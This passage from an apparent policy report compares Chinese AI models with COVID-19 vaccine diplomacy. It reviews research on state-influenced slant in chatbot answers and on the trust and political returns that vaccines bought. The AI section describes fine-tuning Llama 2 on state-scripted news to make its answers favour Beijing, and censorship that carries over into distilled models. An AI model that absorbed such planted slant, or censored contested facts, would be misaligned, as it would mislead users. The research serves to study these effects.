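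By contrast, Reporters Without Borders found in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The organization tested chatbots rather than models reached through an API, so filters in the products might explain the difference. For most recipient states, answers in English, Spanish or Arabic matter more than answers in Mandarin, and the evidence for those three languages is mixed.

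American models' answers also change with the language of the question. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human readers, who didn't know which language each answer came from, judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3 per cent of pairs. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent.

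The likely cause is training data. Waight and colleagues traced 1.64 per cent of the documents in a large public Chinese-language training set to text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Across 37 other countries, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free. Beijing can thus influence the answers of American models by filling the Chinese-language internet with its own text, without releasing a model.

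### Downloaded copies and further training

A host can block a question before the model sees it or delete the answer afterwards. Downloading the weights removes those filters but not what the model learned in training. Naseh and others, cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 did not come only from the API. It persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from R1. *What a Model Refuses* also found the gap between China and other countries among open-weight models. A hosted app can add further restrictions. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw censorship of whole conversations and accounts as well as single answers.

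Owners of a copy can also train it further, which can quickly change the political views it expresses. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on 6,400 documents of Chinese state-scripted news. The retrained model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to Beijing than the original's almost 80 per cent of the time.

It is less clear whether training removes a slant as easily. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT, an American company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, and found that the new model did not inherit the censorship. DeepSeek's answer denied that there was any evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer stated that the evidence showed the camps existed. But *Guided Intelligence*, from the Swedish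 Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded guidance.

These findings may not conflict. A developer who distils a model can choose which answers to copy, whereas one who fine-tunes Kimi starts with everything Kimi has learned. The censorship found earlier in distilled versions of R1 may not have come from R1, because some of those versions were built on Qwen, another Chinese model. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it had a commercial reason to welcome the result because it sells customised models to cautious financial firms.

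### From a slanted answer to a changed opinion

People encounter a slant only if they ask about something it affects. Waight and colleagues repeated their language comparison with questions that real people had typed in Chinese, including 822 ChatGPT prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern, so Chinese-speaking users of American models do encounter the slant. No one seems to have published how often people abroad ask Chinese models political questions. A programmer who wants working code, or a health ministry that summarises patient records, would seldom ask them. But questions that don't seem political can also be affected. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall.

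Chatbots can change opinions. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate a chatbot that argued against their view on government surveillance or social media. Half the groups heard that the chatbot was American and half that it was Chinese, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. On a 100-point scale, average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8, or 0.59 standard deviations. The study had no control group without a debate, so some of that shift might have happened anyway. The comparison between labels doesn't have this problem, and it showed no meaningful difference in how far opinions moved, although people told that the chatbot was Chinese trusted its intentions somewhat less at the start.

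A specific warning of bias seems to reduce a model's persuasive effect more than a national label does. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of the 2,144 Americans in their study, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent.

One large experiment, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), did include a Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, either about policy proposals or, as a control, about travel. The policy conversations shifted opinions, with no significant overall difference between the models. But the proposals concerned American taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and rules for chatbots. None concerned China, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal the slant that other tests found.

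No published experiment appears to have measured how discussing China with a Chinese model affects the views of people in a recipient state. Such a study might randomly assign Kenyans to a Chinese or an American model, have them ask about Taiwan or Chinese loans in English and Swahili, and survey them before, just after and a month later. The Chinese model could make people friendlier to Beijing, or more suspicious of it if the model refuses to answer or responds with slogans.

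## Effects of vaccine and mask diplomacy on public opinion

Nobody has yet measured whether a free AI model improves its users' opinion of the country it came from, but researchers have measured how supplying masks and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic affected countries' reputations. The most careful study found that trust in the supplying country rose modestly within months of vaccination, most clearly for China. A study in South Korea found no rise for the United States.

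### What China and the United States supplied

By March 2020 China had largely contained its first outbreak and, as the virus spread elsewhere, began sending masks, test kits and medical teams abroad. That May, President Xi Jinping pledged $2 billion to fight the pandemic. AidData's *Mapping China's COVID-19 aid footprint* draws on 2,700 records of Chinese aid to 157 developing countries and territories, including more than 2,000 donations of medical equipment. Fuchs, Kaplan and colleagues used Chinese customs records to show that this aid was mainly masks and protective gear at first and mainly vaccines later. China's non-medical aid meanwhile fell by 16.3 per cent.

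By June 2022 China had supplied more than 2.2 billion vaccine doses to over 120 countries, according to *Failure of China’s COVID-19 health diplomacy in wining hearts and minds* (Li, Yang and Li, 2024). Many of these were ordinary sales. According to an early draft of *Vaccine Diplomacy* (Barham, Daly and colleagues, 2021), by autumn 2021 China had sold Latin America 386 million doses, of which 226 million had arrived, and donated 2 million. The United States had donated 38 million, and its companies had also sold doses. China delivered early, when other vaccines were scarce, but Nolte (2023) found that its lead in the region disappeared in the second half of 2021.

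"Vaccine diplomacy" covers both gifts and sales of vaccines. In either case, the people vaccinated usually pay nothing, and they may credit the foreign government, their own government or the manufacturer.

### Trust before and after vaccination in Latin America

In *Vaccine Diplomacy* (*World Politics*, 2023), Barham and colleagues surveyed 7,080 people online in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru in January 2021, just as mass vaccination was about to begin. In May and June they again surveyed those who had become eligible for a vaccine. Both times they asked how much people trusted the governments of China, India, Russia, Britain and the United States.

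Someone who likes China may seek out a Chinese vaccine, so comparing everyone who got one vaccine with everyone who got another would be misleading. Barham and colleagues compared people in the same country who had become eligible for vaccination at about the same time. Clinics mostly gave out whatever had arrived, so chance largely decided which vaccine a person got. The researchers also adjusted for how much each person had trusted each government in January.

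The main analysis covers 709 people who had received at least one dose and could say which country they thought had developed it. On a four-point scale, they trusted that country's government 0.17 points more than people who had received another country's vaccine did. This difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. The share of people with some or a lot of trust was 7 percentage points higher. Barham and colleagues calculate that this is about three times the gain in approval that follows a visit by a foreign leader.

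The study also included an experiment with 1,652 people, both vaccinated and unvaccinated. A randomly chosen half saw a bar chart of where their country's doses had come from, and then everyone answered the questions about trust again.

| Supplier | Share trusting its government, among people who had another country's vaccine | Change from having its vaccine, in percentage points | Change from seeing the chart, in percentage points |
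|---|---|---|---|
| China | 35% | +10.0 | +8.7 |
| Britain | 70% | +10.9 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| United States | 67% | +6.8 (not significant) | +3.5 |
| Russia | 51% | −4.7 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) |

China is the only supplier with a clear gain in both columns. The British result is based on few people, since only about a tenth of the sample had received a British vaccine. Russia's vaccine had reached only Argentina among the six countries.

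The study's best-known figure, a 12-point gain in trust, compares people who learned that a country was their largest supplier with people who learned that it was their smallest. The gap is partly due to trust in the smallest supplier falling somewhat. Averaged over all five suppliers, the chart raised trust by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. The chart therefore helped the leading suppliers more than suppliers in general.

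#### What people thought the suppliers wanted

Barham and colleagues also asked why people thought foreign governments were supplying vaccines, allowing more than one answer. Of the vaccinated respondents, 48 per cent named stopping the spread of COVID-19 around the world and 37 per cent named profit. Receiving a country's vaccine made people about 4 points more likely to think that its government wanted to stop the virus, and 6 points more likely to think that it wanted to win support abroad. People evidently trusted the supplier more even though they noticed the diplomatic motive.

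*Vaccine Diplomacy* concludes that trust rises mainly because people come to see the supplier as serving a common good. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that trust rose. In the chart experiment, trust rose by nearly the same amount among people who mostly saw generous motives (0.085 points) and those who mostly saw selfish ones (0.070 points). Barham and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the chart may also have changed which group a person fell into. A simpler explanation is that people thought better of a government that had delivered something they badly needed, whatever its reasons.

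#### How far the result extends

Barham and colleagues designed their first survey to study vaccine hesitancy, so they left out the 38 per cent of people who were willing to have a vaccine within two months of its becoming available. The sample was also older, richer and better educated than the general population. Weighting the answers to match each country's census gave similar results, but weighting can't correct for differences that a census doesn't record, such as reluctance to be vaccinated. Reluctant people might be grateful to a supplier once the vaccine turned out well, or they might be harder to win over than most.

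The earliest of the six campaigns began on 19 January 2021 and the last interviews took place in June. Nobody in the study could have received a vaccine from their country's campaign much more than five months before their interview, and most had received it far more recently. In the chart experiment, people answered the questions about trust within minutes of seeing the chart.

Other research on the region is less consistent. *Undermining U.S. reputation* (Urdinez, 2024) also found a significant rise in trust in China, according to Li and colleagues. An earlier study by Urdinez and Winters found that people in households that had received a Chinese vaccine felt warmer towards China than people in households that hadn't, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

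### American vaccines in South Korea

In *The Effect of Vaccine Provision on Foreign Policy Public Opinion*, Bae and Lee (2022) studied whether American vaccines made South Koreans like the United States more. They surveyed 3,459 people in August 2021, when vaccines were still scarce, and 2,006 of them again in January 2022, when nearly every adult who wanted a vaccine had one.

The main comparison is between people who got vaccinated between the two surveys, almost all with American vaccines, and people who were already vaccinated at the time of the first. If American vaccines created goodwill, the first group's opinion of the United States should have risen more than the second group's. It fell by 0.04 points relative to the second group's, on a scale of about ten points, which is well within the margin of error. Given that margin, a gain of more than about 0.05 points is unlikely.

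Bae and Lee found no gain even though their comparison may have been biased toward showing one, which makes the result more convincing. The people who already had a vaccine may have warmed to the United States before the first survey and cooled by the second, which would have made the newly vaccinated group look better by comparison.

#### Donated doses

The South Korean government had bought most of these vaccines. But the United States donated about 1.4 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in the summer of 2021, around the time of a summit between the two countries' leaders. Korean officials reserved these doses mainly for military reservists and men with civil defence duties. The donation got heavy news coverage, and people booked all the online appointments within 18 hours, so recipients probably knew where the vaccine came from.

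Because of a risk of blood clots, only people aged 30 or over could have the vaccine that the United States donated to South Korea. Bae and Lee compared men just above and just below this age limit, who should otherwise be much alike. The eligible men did not have a higher opinion of the United States. However, the test covered only 251 men, and few of the eligible ones had received the donated vaccine, so a gain of as much as 0.9 points among those who had would still fall within the margin of error. The study therefore gives strong evidence that purchased vaccines did not improve America's image in South Korea, but only weak evidence about donated ones.

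Bae and Lee found that men who were eligible for the donated vaccine were more willing for South Korea to send vaccines to poorer countries, which they describe as paying the favour forward. But the estimate comes from 127 men, and it implies that receiving the donated vaccine raised support for aid by 3.2 points on a seven-point scale, enough to move someone from the middle of the scale past the top. In the larger comparison between the two surveys, vaccination had no significant effect on support for aid.

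The Korean and Latin American results conflict less than they appear to. In Latin America, too, the gain for the United States from having its vaccine was too uncertain to distinguish from zero on the simpler measure of trust, whereas China's gain was clear. Many South Koreans have known the United States as an ally all their lives, so they may have learned little from one more American product. Many Latin Americans had far less experience of China, and most of them didn't trust its government, so a working vaccine was more likely to change their minds.

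### Telling Italians about foreign help

Italy was the first Western country hit hard by COVID-19, and both China and the United States publicised their help there. For *Does it matter that an ally is democratic during crises?*, Coticchia, Di Giulio and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 2,100 Italians in July 2020, just after the first wave. They used five of the experiment's seven groups, each with about 300 people. Everyone read a short description of the emergency, and four of the five groups then read that Chinese or American help had either saved some lives or been insufficient.

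The main question was whether it was important for Italy to favour relations with democratic countries, and 61 per cent of the sample said it was. Reading that Chinese help had saved lives made people 7 per cent less likely to say so. Reading that American help had saved lives made them more likely to, but this effect was significant only among people who later remembered which country they had read about. Neither message about insufficient help had a significant effect.

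The 7 per cent reduction is suggestive at best. It passed only a lenient significance test, which an ineffective message would pass about one time in ten. If none of the four messages worked, the chance that at least one would pass is about one in three. A different statistical model gave stronger evidence that the positive message about China had an effect. But by chance, the people who read that message were more committed to democracy than the other groups, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

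Coticchia and colleagues also asked people to rate the importance of China and the United States as allies on a seven-point scale. None of the messages changed either rating. Chinese aid may therefore have made some Italians a little less concerned about whether an ally is a democracy, without making China seem a more important ally. The Chinese government might welcome that effect, though it is a much smaller success than winning Italians over.

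The experiment also tested a message, whereas most people who benefit from aid receive an object or a service. After reading the positive message about China, the 6 per cent of respondents who had lost a friend or relative to COVID-19 were more likely than other readers to prefer democratic allies, perhaps because they found the claim that Chinese aid had saved lives unconvincing, or because they blamed China for the pandemic.

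### When a country's image affects its vaccine

In another group of experiments, researchers varied which country a vaccine came from and asked people whether they wanted it. These experiments measure how much a country's existing image helps or harms its vaccine, which researchers call a country-of-origin effect. Vaccine diplomacy is meant to work in the other direction, with a good vaccine improving the image of the country that made it. Commentators sometimes cite these experiments as evidence about vaccine diplomacy, but the experiments don't test whether that improvement happens.

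In September 2023, Heinrich, Kobayashi and Motta asked 1,110 people in the United States to imagine a flu pandemic in which no American vaccine would be ready for at least six months (*Which foreign vaccine should the government purchase in a pandemic?*, 2024). Each person judged 12 hypothetical vaccines, one at a time. The vaccines varied at random in country of origin (China, Russia, Germany or Britain), effectiveness, side effects and whether the World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed them.

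In an experiment with Americans, support for buying a vaccine was nearly half a standard deviation lower if it came from China or Russia than if it came from Germany or Britain. Lowering a vaccine's protection against severe illness from 70 to 50 per cent reduced support by less, a little over a third of a standard deviation. Participants therefore preferred a clearly worse vaccine from a country they liked to a better one from China or Russia. A WHO endorsement raised support by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it helped all the vaccines about equally, so it did not narrow the gap.

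Nagao, Liu and colleagues (*Vaccine diplomacy*, 2025) ran a survey experiment in Zimbabwe, a country that vaccine diplomacy targeted, on people's willingness to take American and Chinese vaccines. The effect of a vaccine's country of origin depended on what people already thought of that country and, for Chinese vaccines, on which party they supported. In another survey, reported by Global Press Journal, nearly half the respondents were suspicious of the vaccines because they didn't trust Zimbabwe and China working together.

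Neither experiment measured whether opinions of the supplier changed, so the results don't show how much goodwill a donation will bring. They do suggest that vaccine diplomacy has a limit. The people who most dislike a supplier are the most likely to refuse its vaccine, and a vaccine can't improve a country's reputation with people who refuse it.

Simple surveys are an unreliable way to measure a vaccine's effect on public opinion. Suppose a pollster finds that 60 per cent of people who had a Chinese vaccine trust China, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. The vaccine might have raised trust by 20 points. But the same figures would appear if it had changed nobody's mind and people who already trusted China had been more willing to have it. Barham and colleagues tried to solve this problem by comparing people whose choice of vaccine was limited and by asking about trust beforehand.

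### Gifts through governments that people distrust

A foreign state usually has to deliver its aid through the recipient's government, so people may judge the donor and the government together. Li and colleagues argue that this spoiled China's health diplomacy in Thailand and the Philippines. If many people already distrust their government, the opposition can use every problem with the aid to attack that government, and the donor's reputation suffers too.

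Many Thais had opposed Prayut Chan-o-cha since he took power in a coup in 2014. His government started mass vaccination only in June 2021, during a severe wave of infections, and relied heavily on a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac. Protesters demanded Prayut's resignation and American-style mRNA vaccines, which were more effective. The main opposition party alleged corruption, pointing to a gap of 2 billion baht between the approved budgets and the prices paid for five batches of Sinovac. The Chinese embassy publicly defended the vaccine, and Thai officials warned that criticism could harm foreign relations. According to Li and colleagues, the warning made people more suspicious. The government announced in October that it would stop using Sinovac.

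One Thai scholar thought the anger at Sinovac was really directed at Prayut. If so, China lost goodwill partly because of a dispute that had little to do with China, and a better vaccine might not have fully prevented the loss.

China sent the Philippines about 60 million doses by the end of 2022, twice as many as it sent Thailand. The Philippines fits the argument less well because President Rodrigo Duterte remained popular throughout. Filipinos disagreed with him mainly about his friendly approach to China, which claims some of the same waters in the South China Sea as the Philippines. Chinese ships gave them a reason to distrust Beijing that was unrelated to their opinion of their own government.

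Li and colleagues measured opinion using annual surveys by the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. The share of Thai respondents with little or no confidence that China would "do the right thing" in world affairs fell in 2022, then rose above its pre-pandemic level in 2023. Each year, at least three quarters of Filipino respondents worried about China's economic influence in the region. These surveys are a poor guide to ordinary people's views because they mainly reach officials, academics, business people and others who follow regional affairs.

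Li and colleagues chose two countries where China failed to improve its image, which is a further weakness. Without a similar country where people trusted their government and China's image improved, the cases can't show that distrust caused the failure. They also can't show what opinion would have been if China had sent nothing. They are most useful for showing in detail how people used a delivery of vaccines against their opponents in a domestic dispute, which a survey of individual recipients would probably miss.

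### Early reports of Chinese success

According to many early accounts, China was winning the contest. The most striking scenes were in Serbia, where President Aleksandar Vučić welcomed Chinese aid at Belgrade airport and kissed the Chinese flag, according to *Discourse Wars and Mask Diplomacy*. China's official press covered him warmly. But such events show what a president and some editors wanted the public to think, and the public may not have agreed.

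Li and colleagues review several early studies that also reported gains. Vannarith argued in 2021 that China's soft power had grown in mainland Southeast Asia. The same year, Chen found signs that health aid had made European attitudes to China more favourable. Kowalski found that the aid succeeded in Serbia and Czechia but failed in Romania and Poland, and thought it mattered whether officials had publicly welcomed it. This is consistent with the Thai case, as long as people trust the official who welcomes the aid.

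Later assessments have been less favourable. AidData cites a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found that China's image improved in some developing countries in Asia and Africa but that results were mixed overall. Nolte concludes that China limited the damage to its image in Latin America fairly well early in the pandemic but did not gain lasting sympathy. *The soft power cost of COVID-19 in OECD countries (2025)* uses Pew Research Center surveys to compare opinions of the Chinese and American governments in richer countries before and after COVID-19, and describes the outcome as "lose-lose" in its title.

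Where national opinion of China fell, it might have fallen further without the vaccines, because many people blamed China for the outbreak and, in the Philippines, the maritime dispute continued. In the AmericasBarometer, a large regional survey, trust in the Chinese government fell from 47 per cent in 2018–19 to 38 per cent in 2021. Barham and colleagues found that Chinese vaccines raised trust in 2021, which is compatible with an overall fall. Some of the fall may also be due to the survey's switch from face-to-face interviews to telephone calls between the two rounds.

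### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing different things. The Latin American panel compared one supplier's vaccine with another's, the main Korean analysis compared people vaccinated at different times, and the Thai and Philippine cases followed national opinion over several years. A vaccine could easily produce a gain in the first kind of comparison and no visible change in the last.

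Rival suppliers can also cancel out each other's gains. For example, half of a country's people might receive a Chinese vaccine and half an American one. If each vaccine raises trust in the government that supplied it by 7 points among recipients, trust in each government rises by 3.5 points nationally, and neither gains on the other. China had its best chance to gain on the United States in early 2021, when it was often the only large supplier. That advantage shrank as American deliveries increased.

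The quality of a vaccine probably also affects how recipients see the country that supplied it. At the time of Barham and colleagues' second survey, people generally thought all the vaccines worked well against severe illness. New variants later exposed larger differences between them. Someone who was grateful for a Chinese vaccine in April might have felt differently after catching COVID-19 in August, or after hearing that neighbouring countries were getting a better vaccine. No study appears to have followed the same recipients long enough to find out.

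People must also know which country supplied a vaccine before they can give that country credit. In the Latin American study, 1,068 people said they had been vaccinated, but only 741 could name a country they thought had developed their vaccine. The analysis leaves out the other three in ten, who are unlikely to have changed their opinion of a supplier they couldn't identify. If the vaccine had no effect on their opinions, the average gain across everyone vaccinated would be about 5 points instead of 7.

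The effect of aid on public opinion may also depend on the type of aid. *Vaccine Diplomacy* cites research showing that Chinese aid projects in six African countries made people like China less, and that Chinese trade, aid and investment had no average effect on opinion in Latin America. A road or a port benefits people less directly than a vaccine, which a person may receive while afraid of dying, and local residents may associate such projects with debt or corruption.

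### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

The Latin American panel is the best guide to the size of the effect, because it measured trust beforehand and people had limited choice of vaccine. Within the margin of error, trust rose by about 3 to 11 points for all suppliers together and by about 1 to 19 points for China alone. The Korean panel suggests that the effect can also be close to zero, at least for a supplier that people already know well.

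A rough calculation shows what the Chinese figure might mean for a whole country. Suppose 60 per cent of adults have a Chinese vaccine, 70 per cent of those know where it came from, and trust in China rises by 10 points among the people who know. National trust in China would then rise by

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.2 points

The estimated gain is 4 points, but with the margin of error it could be anything from less than 1 point to almost 8. A 4-point rise might be just large enough for a pollster to detect in a large national survey, and it is less than half the fall that the AmericasBarometer recorded over the same period.

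There is less evidence on how long the gain lasts. It supports a gain that lasts for weeks and perhaps a few months after vaccination, while the pandemic is still people's main worry. Aid that continues for years may do better. An earlier evaluation of PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV/AIDS, found that it raised approval of the US government in recipient countries. But PEPFAR kept paying for treatment year after year, whereas most vaccine suppliers had finished within about two years. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same people again, so it is unknown whether any of the trust those suppliers gained in 2021 remains.

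## What governments gave in return for vaccines, and how far the parallel holds

The clearest political return China got for its COVID-19 vaccines came from a threat to withhold them. In June 2021 Ukraine took its name off a statement about human rights in Xinjiang two days after signing it, reportedly because Beijing had threatened to block a vaccine shipment. Many other governments thanked China, held ceremonies and signed contracts. Few of them clearly changed a policy because of vaccines, and some had been moving closer to China before any vaccines arrived.

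### Who received masks and vaccines

Researchers know more about where vaccines went than about what suppliers got in return. Sending more doses to friendly countries shows whom a donor favours, but those countries may not have become any friendlier as a result.

Telias and Urdinez (2022), in *China's Foreign Aid Political Drivers*, recorded 537 donations of medical goods to 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean between February and June 2020. China gave goods worth $128 million and Taiwan $23 million. China ranks its diplomatic partners by level, and each higher level was associated with about 50 per cent more aid. Six of the nine countries that recognised Taiwan instead of Beijing received nothing from China. Companies and foundations also favoured countries friendly to China. The foundation of Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba, apparently gave nothing to countries without diplomatic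 relations with Beijing.

Chinese customs records for the same countries and months show only $6 million of donations, so the totals are uncertain. When Telias and Urdinez repeated their analysis with those records, partnership level still mattered, but the penalty for recognising Taiwan was too small to distinguish from chance.

Political ties also helped countries that were buying masks. *Mask wars* (Fuchs, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) compares China's mask exports with its exports of similar products before and after the outbreak. Mask exports to countries with closer political ties to China grew more, particularly where those ties were with individual Chinese provinces. Sister-city relationships also seem to have reduced the early price rises. An earlier analysis by the same group, summarised by the German science news service idw, found that a city or province partnership was associated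 with twice as many aid deliveries.

*The political economy of vaccine distribution and China's Belt and Road Initiative*, by Vadlamannati and Jung, studied 108 member countries. Those where Chinese companies had invested more in Belt and Road projects from 2013 to 2019 were more likely to have received Chinese vaccines by August 2021. One standard deviation more investment raised the odds by 58 per cent, which would turn an even chance into one of about 61 per cent. Investment is still a weak predictor. Given one country that received vaccines and one that didn't, a model using only investment and region would identify the recipient about six times in ten, compared with five for a coin toss.

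The investment came first, so the vaccines can't have caused it. But China sold most of these vaccines, so who received them also depended on who chose to buy. Governments with many Chinese companies in their countries may have found it easier to place an order. Donations are a better guide to what Beijing wanted. *Calling the Shots through Health Diplomacy* (Vadlamannati, Rodrigues Vieira and Song, 2024) covered 213 countries and found that donations favoured Belt and Road members and countries that opposed the United States at the UN. Need also mattered, as poorer countries and those with more COVID-19 deaths were more likely to get Chinese vaccines.

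*Tracking Chinese Aid through China Customs* (Fuchs, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) reports that voting with China at the UN was less closely linked to receiving Chinese aid in 2020 than before the pandemic. Non-government donors supplied 46 per cent of the aid from March to December that year. The link strengthened again in 2021, when vaccines made up most of the aid and the government supplied nearly all of it.

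Other donors also favoured certain countries. Chae found that the United States sent more doses per head to its neighbours, to major allies outside NATO and to countries with a large American military presence. According to *(Mis)using Global Vaccine Inequality* (Ras, 2022), India gave mainly to democracies that were politically close to it and had a large Indian diaspora.

### Ukraine's signature

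On 22 June 2021 Ukraine joined more than 40 countries in calling for independent observers to have immediate access to Xinjiang, where China had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Ukraine withdrew its support two days later. According to the South China Morning Post, the Associated Press cited diplomats from two Western countries as saying that China had threatened to block at least 500,000 vaccine doses. Three Ukrainian lawmakers and a senior official then told RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that China had made threats over both vaccines and trade.

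China's foreign ministry welcomed the withdrawal but denied attaching political conditions to vaccines. It also said it hadn't heard of Ukraine having trouble importing them, according to AP's *China says no strings attached to vaccine shipments overseas*.

Ukraine's reversal is much better evidence of influence than a favorable vote from a country already friendly to Beijing. Ukraine reversed its choice within two days, so long-standing sympathy for Beijing can't explain the change. People on the Ukrainian side also confirmed the threat, although doing so embarrassed their own government.

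The vaccines' contribution is harder to judge. At two doses each, 500,000 doses would protect 250,000 people, well under 1 per cent of Ukraine's population. China was also one of Ukraine's largest trading partners, so the threat to trade may have mattered more. Ukraine also conceded little, because it withdrew only one of more than 40 signatures and the other countries still issued the statement.

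Lithuania cancelled a vaccine donation to Bangladesh after Bangladesh abstained in a UN vote on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Quartz's *Lithuania cancelled its vaccine donation to Bangladesh*. The cancellation came too late to change that vote, though it may have served as a warning to other recipients. Alexandra Phelan, a global health specialist, objected to taking life-saving vaccines from people because of what their government had done.

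### Recognition of Taiwan

Diplomatic recognition is a useful test because a government either recognises Beijing or doesn't, and the date of any switch is public. ChinaPower, a research project at CSIS, found in data up to September 2021 that the promise of vaccines had persuaded none of Taiwan's 15 diplomatic allies to switch recognition to Beijing.

Paraguay came under the most visible pressure. In March 2021 its foreign ministry said brokers had offered Chinese vaccines if it cut ties with Taiwan. The ministry had no proof that the brokers were acting for Beijing, and the Chinese government denied any role, according to The Diplomat's *Paraguay Says Chinese Brokers Offered Vaccines for Diplomatic Recognition* (2021). Paraguay kept its ties with Taiwan and got no Chinese vaccines.

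Paraguay used the vaccine offers to bargain with its friends. After the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, reminded Paraguay's president who his allies were, the foreign minister, Euclides Acevedo, said on television that Paraguay wanted "proof of their love", as the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Honduras also recognised Taiwan and had no Chinese vaccines, according to AS/COA's *Vaccines Reignite China vs. Taiwan Debate in Latin America*. In May its president said he might open a trade office in China to get some. Horvath cites a Financial Times report from the same month that Washington would send vaccines to Latin America after one of Taiwan's allies had warned of a turn to China. Evidently, a poor country with two rival suppliers can also put pressure on them.

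Honduras did switch diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing, in March 2023. By then vaccines were plentiful, and a new president, Xiomara Castro, had raised the idea during her 2021 election campaign. Her government also wanted more money than Taiwan was giving. Vaccines probably had little to do with the decision.

Nicaragua fits the idea of an exchange better. It switched recognition from Taiwan to Beijing on 10 December 2021 and received its first Chinese vaccines three days later, as Fuchs and colleagues note in their customs study. Three days is very little time to arrange a delivery, so the two governments had probably discussed it beforehand. But the vaccines look more like a welcome gift than the reason for the switch, because other motives were at least as strong. President Daniel Ortega had recognised Beijing once before, in the 1980s, and the United States had just imposed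 new sanctions over an election in which he had jailed his main opponents.

Guyana had recognised Beijing since 1972, so it had no diplomatic recognition to switch. In early February 2021 its agreement to host a Taiwanese office became public, China objected, and Guyana cancelled the agreement the same day. Donated Chinese vaccines arrived about a month later. Guyana might have expected to lose them if it went ahead with the office, but China would have objected just as strongly in a year without a pandemic.

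Taiwan's own gifts did little to keep recipients loyal. Paraguay, Nicaragua and Honduras received the most from Taiwan in Telias and Urdinez's data, but Nicaragua and Honduras cut diplomatic ties with it within three years.

### Praise and contracts

China easily obtained public thanks for its vaccines. Officials in 84 countries attended ceremonies for the arrival of Chinese vaccines, according to CSIS ChinaPower, and the leaders of at least 26 countries received a Chinese vaccine in public. Chinese embassies often asked for such events. Polish officials felt pressured to express gratitude for medical supplies, which may have reduced the goodwill China was trying to display.

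Hungary blocked EU statements criticising China in April 2021, a few weeks after buying millions of Chinese doses. But its government was already friendly to Beijing, which helps explain both decisions. In 2017 it had refused to sign a joint letter about the reported torture of Chinese lawyers. Bangladesh, which had no such record of siding with Beijing, publicly rejected a Chinese warning about its relations with the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) shortly before its Chinese vaccines arrived.

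The most certain return was money, because about 96 per cent of the doses China had agreed to supply by September 2021 were sales. Fourteen countries also agreed to produce Chinese vaccines locally, and 27 hosted trials. These deals helped Chinese companies regardless of their diplomatic effect.

A contract in another industry would be stronger evidence of influence. Fuchs and colleagues repeat a report that Brazil dropped a decision to bar the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network in order to obtain vaccines. Brazil did need Chinese vaccines badly in early 2021, and its communications minister asked Huawei for help getting them. However, Brazilian phone companies had always opposed a ban because replacing Huawei's equipment would have been expensive. President Jair Bolsonaro also had less reason to impose one after Donald Trump, who had pressed for it, left office that January. The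 vaccine shortage may have hastened the decision without changing it.

### Votes at the United Nations

Commentators sometimes read too much into a single vote. When Kenya and Gabon abstained in the Security Council on the Ukraine crisis in early 2022, an analyst called it "payback time" for Russian and Chinese vaccines. Cockerell, in *Russia's vaccine diplomacy is eviscerated as Ukraine invasion rumbles on*, points out that about a month later both countries voted in the General Assembly to condemn Russia's invasion. Any obligation they felt was therefore short-lived.

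A proper test would compare changes in voting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries with Chinese vaccines voted with China 80 per cent of the time before the pandemic and 83 per cent afterwards, while other countries went from 70 to 72. The gap between the groups is now 11 points, but it was 10 before the pandemic. Vaccines could account for at most the 1-point increase, if both groups' voting would have changed by the same amount without them. The studies of who received vaccines show that donations went to countries that voted against the United States, so a simple comparison of recipients with other countries would find a link even if vaccines had changed no votes.

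Research on ordinary aid has the same difficulty. Kamanga (2025) found that, among 93 developing countries, those that voted with the United States received larger aid commitments from Western donors, so votes can attract aid as well as be influenced by it. Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached*, concluded that commercial Chinese aid brings recipients' foreign policy closer to China's. Such aid usually finances projects over several years, which gives recipients a continuing reason to stay on good terms with China.

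The best-known estimate of what a donor will pay for influence comes from a 2006 study by the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker. They found that American aid to a country rose by an average of 59 per cent while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, where one vote can matter a great deal, and fell back soon after it left. If the United States paid that much for two years of possible influence, a single shipment of medical goods should not win much. The median Latin American or Caribbean country received Chinese donations worth about $0.8 million, according to data from Telias and Urdinez.

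A state can also lose influence to another supplier if that influence depends on continuing finance. The working paper *Shifting political influence* argues that governments that have borrowed heavily from China move towards Western positions during a debt crisis, when they hope for Western aid and expect little relief from Beijing.

### Vaccines and models compared

A hosted model resembles a vaccine that people must keep taking, because the supplier can cut off access at any time. Downloaded weights are more like a published vaccine recipe, except that the recipient also gets the finished product and can copy it.

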